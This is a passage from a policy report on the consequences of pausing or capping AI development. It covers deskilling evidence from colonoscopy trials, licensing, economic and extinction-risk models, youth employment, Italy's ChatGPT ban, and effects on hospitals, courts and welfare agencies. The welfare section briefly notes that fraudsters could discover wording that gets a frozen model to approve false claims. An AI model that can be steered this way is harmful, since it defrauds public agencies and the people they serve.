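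Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Refusing to fund a project is much easier to defend in court than punishing someone for publishing. Withholding funding worked reasonably well for pathogen research, which relies heavily on public money. AI companies pay for frontier research themselves, so the same policy would restrict universities more than the company laboratories that most worry the treaty's supporters.

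The boundaries could also deter legal work. Nobody can know beforehand whether an idea will "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and a student with three years of funding would have too little time to start again if their thesis were banned in the second year. Many would choose topics less likely to be banned. The draft lets researchers ask for a ruling, but it sets no deadline for one and gives them no right to appeal to a court. A fast, published ruling that protected the student from later reversals would remove much of this fear.

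A more serious objection is that the restrictions could slow the safety research that is supposed to end the limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A ban on improving general-purpose training might have stopped that research. The division could let such work continue as controlled research, but if the researchers couldn't publish their results, fewer people could find the mistakes. Governments would then have to rely on evidence that most experts hadn't seen to judge whether alignment was solved.

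Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible and expect little effect outside AI. They say an authoritarian government could abuse parts of their treaty, including the tracking of researchers. Their strongest reply is that without a research ban, governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. If that is correct, restricting a few thousand specialists would intrude less on people's freedom than monitoring everyone's computer. The argument is much weaker for a pause of a year or two, because methods would probably not improve enough in that time to make such monitoring necessary.

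### Whether AI wears away expert skill

Other departments could continue their research, but a freeze wouldn't solve the problem of training people in medicine, law and engineering. If AI stays too weak to replace experts, society will still need new ones. About a seventh of a profession retires during a five-year pause, if careers last 35 years and ages are evenly spread. Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by searching through documents and writing first drafts, and junior engineers by doing routine calculations. Existing AI can often do these tasks, and it would stay in use during a freeze.

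The best evidence on how using AI affects professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

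The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, the doctors missed a growth they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

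But the study was observational, and the patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but couldn't rule out hidden differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how many they find.

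Some of the other results don't fit a simple loss of skill. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. If the AI was helping, part of the fall may have come from a change in patients. Detection also fell most at the centres that had done best beforehand, as it would if they had been lucky in the first period. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

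The AI seems to help when compared with the 22.4% that doctors achieved on days without it, but not when compared with the 28.4% from before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI if their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided skill had already declined. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

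A later trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one growth (polyp) of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

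| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their rate was still higher than at the start after the AI was removed, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last period. The experienced doctors showed no significant change, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. The confidence interval for their change includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary learning over the months could have hidden some decline.

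Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Under a freeze, most professionals would keep their AI, so the Polish situation is more relevant. In a more encouraging three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors kept using AI and their unaided detection didn't decline. The letter *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal", though Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of extra experience could again have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. This evidence justifies a randomised trial but doesn't establish that AI generally makes experienced professionals worse.

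### Training and licensing new professionals

Students might never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* warns that trainees who follow the AI's markings may not learn to recognise subtle changes in the bowel or to explore it for themselves. The Norwegian trial doesn't settle this, since even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining it. Nobody has yet shown how well doctors perform without AI if they trained with it from their first day.

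Licensing bodies could require trainees to reach a set standard without AI before they use it. *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American trainees, recommends clear benchmarks for finding polyps by eye, then a gradual increase in AI use. Current licences often depend on time served. New solicitors in England need two years of qualifying work experience, and American engineers typically need four years of experience for a full licence. A trainee who spent those years approving an AI's drafts might meet the requirement without learning to write one. Regulators could instead require a set number of contracts, designs or diagnoses that the trainee produced alone and a senior colleague checked.

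Training without AI can harm clients and patients. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 percentage points, so without it they might miss a polyp in about one patient in 13. A supervisor could reduce the harm by watching the AI's markings on a screen that the trainee can't see and pointing out anything missed before the examination ends. In law or engineering, a trainee could finish a draft before comparing it with the AI's version. Both methods take senior staff's time, and an employer who pays for it may lose the trainee to a competitor. Requiring all employers to train this way would reduce that disadvantage.

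Qualified professionals might need regular practice too. American pilots may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that automation was weakening their skills. A medical regulator could similarly require doctors to work some days without AI. Experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so such days would probably do their patients little harm.

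Checking individual doctors would be harder than requiring them to practise. To reliably detect a fall in a doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a regulator would need roughly 800 unaided examinations by that doctor before the change and 800 after it. Few doctors could do that many soon enough for the result to be useful. Regulators could instead use recorded examinations with known polyps, so that every doctor faced the same cases, but finding a polyp on a recording doesn't test how well a doctor handles the camera.

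A freeze would make these rules easier to write. Regulators could find out where an approved model fails and require professionals to practise those cases. They would also have more reason to, because a frozen model would keep making the same kinds of mistakes until the limit ended, and someone would have to be able to catch them. If AI kept improving, a professional body might spend years designing an unaided test only to find that the skill no longer mattered, or that AI had become reliable at most tasks while people still had to handle the rare failures.

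## Jobs, the economy and public services

A freeze on training new AI models would not stop employers from adopting existing ones, and most employers have not yet done so. About 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in March 2031, during the last year of a five-year pause that began today.

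The 22% is a rough measure because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or AI agents handle half its orders. Use can therefore also grow a great deal inside firms that already have AI.

### Stopping training or stopping the spread

An economic model from Anthropic separates how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, and how much it improves each task. Separating these factors also helps in judging a limit on AI capability. Suppose AI can help with 30% of the work in an economy, firms use it for 22% of that work, and it makes the work it is used for 20% more productive. Total productivity then rises by 0.30 × 0.22 × 0.20, or about 1.3%. The table shows how the result changes as these invented numbers vary.

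| | Work AI can help with | Share of that work where firms use it | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 22% | 1.3% |
| Training stops, use spreads | 30% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Training continues, use doesn't spread | 60% | 22% | 2.6% |
| Both continue | 60% | 80% | 9.6% |

In this example, a training freeze gives up half of the eventual gain but still allows productivity to rise well above today's level. Stopping the spread of existing AI gives up more. Some limits, such as Sanders's data-centre moratorium, would do that unintentionally. Existing sites could go on training new models while hospitals and businesses competed for the limited capacity to run them. Fist and colleagues want policy to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally to speed it up. If AI research became too dangerous, they would push companies to move resources from the riskiest work into making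 existing AI more widely useful.

### Whether today's models could support years of growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project behind Plan A, thinks that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the world over 20 years, about as much as the internet did (podcast interview, Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Fithian and Holliday argued in the Nautilus interview that their ten-year hardwired pause wouldn't crash the American economy. Under their plan, AI companies would still have models to sell and chipmakers would have replacement chips to make. A Semafor reporter expects current models to bring years of innovation and growth if companies build more data centres. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* predicts further gains from new ways of combining AI systems and turning them into products, even if progress slowed a great deal.

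This is plausible, because businesses usually take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. American factories took about forty years after the first power stations opened to get most of the benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. But a transformation like the internet's would be fairly modest compared with what AI forecasts predict. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by about 3% a year for a decade, and then slowed again. Computers and the internet account for only part of that acceleration.

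Growth is far faster in Plan A's own scenario, reaching about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then cap it at one doubling a year by rationing computing power. World output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that one reader quotes on the AI Futures Project blog. These figures are for an economy with AI that outperforms top human experts, the level at which the scenario pauses, so they don't show how fast an economy could grow with the models of December 2026.

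### Investors, research and medicine

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is a little over 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. Under a training freeze, buildings and power connections would keep their value if demand for running existing models grew fast enough to use them. Companies that had ordered chips for training runs that were no longer allowed would cut back first. Cutting the total by a third would remove about $240 billion a year. Part of that would have gone on imported chips, but builders and equipment suppliers would still lose a lot of work.

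Share prices could fall much further than sales. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A valuation like that depends mostly on profits that investors expect years from now. In the simplest formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the return investors want and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. With r at 10% and g at 8%, the company is worth 50 times next year's profit. If a freeze lowers g to 6%, it is worth 25 times, so the shares lose half their value even if the company has lost no customers.

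A freeze would also save AI companies the cost of training new models, and it might protect them from competition, so profits could rise for a while. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose revenue if they slow down, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. A fall in share prices doesn't in itself reduce useful production, but it can lead to a reduction if pension funds and banks hold the shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts recession among the ways a pause could backfire, because people who expect less growth may fight harder over what already exists.

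In a simulation of the years 2025 to 2045, the research organisation RAND found that embracing AI agents could raise annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. If a freeze kept growth at 2% instead of 5.8% for five years, output at the end would be about 17% lower than without the freeze. The loss would probably be smaller, because people would keep the agents they already have. Losses to research and medicine would be harder to measure.

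Suppose that better AI would eventually lead to medical treatments that prevent a tenth of all deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so for every year a limit delayed those treatments, about six million more people would die. But delaying AI training by a year doesn't necessarily delay treatments by a year, because new drugs still need clinical trials and factories, and several proposed limits exempt specialised medical systems.

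### How much risk growth is worth

To decide whether such losses are worth bearing, one has to compare them with the danger that a limit removes. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does this with a deliberately simple model. AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, but each year brings a probability δ that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should keep the AI running as long as

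v < g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

If growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, g/δ equals 10. With logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when that logarithm is 4, at about 55 times today's consumption. At 10% a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The optimal choice in the model is therefore to accept about a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for 55 times today's consumption.

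At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so in the model it is best never to switch the AI on. The best choice also changes if extra consumption loses its value faster. Jones measures this rate with a number called γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility.

| γ | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
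| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the table is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is. The same rule gives a rough test of whether a limit is worthwhile. With v at 6, extra growth is worth having only if the extra yearly risk is less than a sixth of the extra growth. If new models would add three percentage points of growth beyond what existing models provide, a limit would have to remove more than half a percentage point of extinction risk a year to be worthwhile.

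Better medicine can justify running the AI when the answer would otherwise be caution, because fewer ordinary deaths directly offset the risk of extinction, even if people place little value on extra money. In the logarithmic version of the model, with a 2% yearly risk, an average American would never switch the AI on, but someone who consumes a tenth as much would run it for 13 years. A worldwide limit would therefore make poor people give up more than rich ones, unless existing AI could bring them similar gains.

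Jones's simple model overstates the loss from stopping in one respect, because it assumes no growth once the AI is off. It also leaves out what people might learn about safety while they wait.

### When to launch superintelligence

Safety progress is central to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people now alive. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone will otherwise die of something. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without it. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if

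(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

In practice, people can wait for a safer launch. In Bostrom's basic model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the launch is delayed by a year, 2.5% of people will die before a launch they had an 80% chance of surviving, so the delay has to reduce the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile.

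That death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. By Bostrom's own figure, 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.75% of the population a year. If the model used that rate, a reduction of a little over half a percentage point would justify the wait. The difference matters less for delays of several decades, since most people alive today would be old by then.

Bostrom would often get to advanced AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors. His answer changes with several assumptions:

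- If safety research progresses steadily but slowly, the best delay is longer. If it hardly progresses at all, waiting achieves little.
- If people care less about the distant future, they should wait longer, unless superintelligence would also make life much better. In that case, impatience is a reason to launch sooner.
- Old, sick and poor people gain more from an early launch, while young and comfortable people can afford to wait.
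- If future generations count as well, extinction is a far greater loss, and even a very long delay can be justified.

Bostrom leaves that last calculation for future work and stresses that his results alone don't imply a policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A late pause in AI development can also increase risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that keeps accumulating computing power during a pause and so catches up faster afterwards. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to accumulated risk while it lasts but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because the laboratory spends less time with dangerous systems. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises total risk, because the laboratory already has a dangerous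 system. Bostrom favours a late pause because he expects researchers to learn a lot during it. A government would need evidence of such learning before choosing a late pause over an early one. The benefit of an early pause is also uncertain, because it could disappear if the faster catch-up made each step disproportionately dangerous.

### Young workers and the 19% gap

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examine payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and find no sign that AI has destroyed jobs across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since they first reported one in August 2025. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers in the exposed occupations.

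The 19% means that for every 100 of these young people who would be working in exposed occupations if the two groups had kept pace, 81 are. The other 19 didn't necessarily lose a job. They may be unemployed, studying or working in another occupation. Part of the gap could also come from growth in the less exposed jobs.

Researchers disagree about whether AI caused this. The original 2025 paper already adjusted for other economic shocks, but critics, including economists at Google, challenged it immediately, Fortune (2026) reports. Other researchers in the United States and Britain found that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI weakened beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, but ChatGPT appeared only on 30 November of that year. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March, and technology companies that had hired heavily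 during the pandemic were cutting back. Employers often recruit fewer beginners in hard times, which would produce a similar pattern by age.

The gap was still growing in 2026, which makes interest rates a less convincing explanation. AI probably explains some of it, but payroll records can't show how much, because employers chose when to adopt AI and the occupations also differ in other ways. The think tank Brookings says research on AI and jobs is still at an early stage.

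If AI caused the job losses, it was models that already exist that did so. A freeze wouldn't bring those jobs back, and the gap could keep growing as more firms adopted the same tools. It might grow even faster if AI companies moved staff and computing power from research to sales. Kokotajlo would prefer AI companies to automate other people's jobs before their own, because he fears the automation of AI research most. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages.

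A freeze could prevent job losses that depend on more capable AI, such as the replacement of experienced workers whose judgement current models can't match. It could also encourage employers to hire again if they had stopped because they expected next year's model to do the work. A five-year freeze, for example, would give them less reason to leave posts empty. To deal with job losses from today's models, a government would have to restrict how employers use AI or help the people who lose work.

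### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gave economists one natural experiment in taking AI away. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site where they share code, with that of programmers in other countries. The two groups had produced similar amounts before the ban. Italian output fell by about 50% on the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban, then recovered. If the estimate is right, the average Italian programmer lost about one day's work.

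Later research casts doubt even on that result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which superseded the 2023 paper, found that the output of less experienced programmers rose during the ban, while experienced ones did less routine work. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. The direction and size of the effect therefore depend on which programmers and what kind of output researchers measure.

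Many Italians may have kept using AI after Italy banned ChatGPT. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and fell when it ended. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also stayed available. Investors seem to have had more trouble. WashU (2023) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares, a sign that some traders knew more than others. Companies with little analyst coverage and few foreign investors were affected most.

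Italy's ban on ChatGPT is weak evidence about the effects of a long limit. The ban was short, and ChatGPT was only four months old, so few businesses had reorganised their work around it. Programmers who lost today's coding agents would probably suffer much more, but a permanent withdrawal would give employers time to hire people and find substitutes. The ban is more relevant to sudden orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

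### Hospitals

Under a freeze, a hospital, like a school, could buy the same tool that researchers had tested. This matters more in medicine, where trials often take years. The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening enrolled more than 100,000 women from 2021, and its full results on cancer detection appeared in 2025. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those without it and did 44% fewer readings. A similar trial of a general-purpose chatbot would have produced evidence about a product that was no longer sold. If the model had been frozen, hospitals could still buy it and plan their staffing around the results.

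Under a limit on AI capability, health services would go without better general models, which might recognise more rare diseases or summarise a patient's history more reliably. Specialised tools for reading scans would be least affected, wherever the limit exempted them.

A frozen model used in a hospital still needs maintenance. Its training data won't include drug warnings issued after training ended. Staff can supply current guidelines with each question, but that won't correct a fault in the model's reasoning. An exception for safety repairs, which Sanders's superintelligence bill may lack, would therefore matter more to a hospital than the exact compute threshold.

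### Courts

AI changes faster than courts can write rules for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A warning based on that episode was soon out of date, because later products could search for real cases, though they still made mistakes. If the models stayed the same, a court could measure how often each one misstated the law and publish the results. An appeals court's ruling on a tool's reliability would still apply to the tool lawyers were using three years later.

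People who can't afford a lawyer might lose most from a freeze, since they would benefit from a model that gave dependable advice without supervision. But if judges all rely on one model's summary of the law, they may all make the same error, without the disagreements that appeals normally bring to light. Courts could reduce this risk by using at least two models from different developers and having staff check the cases where the models disagree.

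### Welfare agencies

A stable system can still be unsafe, as Australia's "Robodebt" scheme showed. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a simple automated calculation to claim money back from more than 400,000 people on benefits. The calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system treated their claim for unemployment benefit as dishonest. The formula was unlawful but stayed in use for years despite complaints.

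Stability helps only if an agency looks for mistakes and corrects them. An agency that makes a million decisions a year with a model that gets 1% of them wrong would make 50,000 mistakes over a five-year freeze. If better models halved the error rate every year, it would make about 19,400. The agency could prevent some of the extra mistakes by learning where its model fails. If half the mistakes were in 5% of cases, such as those of people with irregular earnings, staff who reviewed all of those cases could prevent up to 25,000 mistakes in five years.

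Fraudsters could study the frozen model too. Once they found wording that got a false claim approved, it would keep working until the agency changed its other checks. The agency would therefore need random human audits throughout the freeze, and claimants would need a quick way to appeal to a person.

### Who gains when no new rivals can enter

All these services would depend on whoever owned the approved models. The Centre for Future Generations expects AI to concentrate power among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners. Under a freeze, a hospital that had spent three years testing one model couldn't easily threaten to switch suppliers, and its current supplier would know that no better product was coming.

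How much the owners gained would depend on what the limit restricted. Under a ceiling on capability, latecomers could keep training until they reached the leaders' level, and competition would push prices down. Kokotajlo wants this. In Plan A, companies in several countries reach the capability level of the pause and sell largely interchangeable products, and they must disclose what is in each model, much as food labels list ingredients. Under the MIRI draft, newcomers couldn't legally catch up that way, so the companies that had finished their models in time could charge more every year even though the product never improved.

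Models that anyone can download would limit what those companies could charge, as long as the best of them were good enough for the job and still legal to run. Public services could also use their size to negotiate better terms. Before committing to a model, a health ministry could agree prices for the whole freeze and insist on the right to run the model in another company's data centre if the owner raised prices or went out of business.
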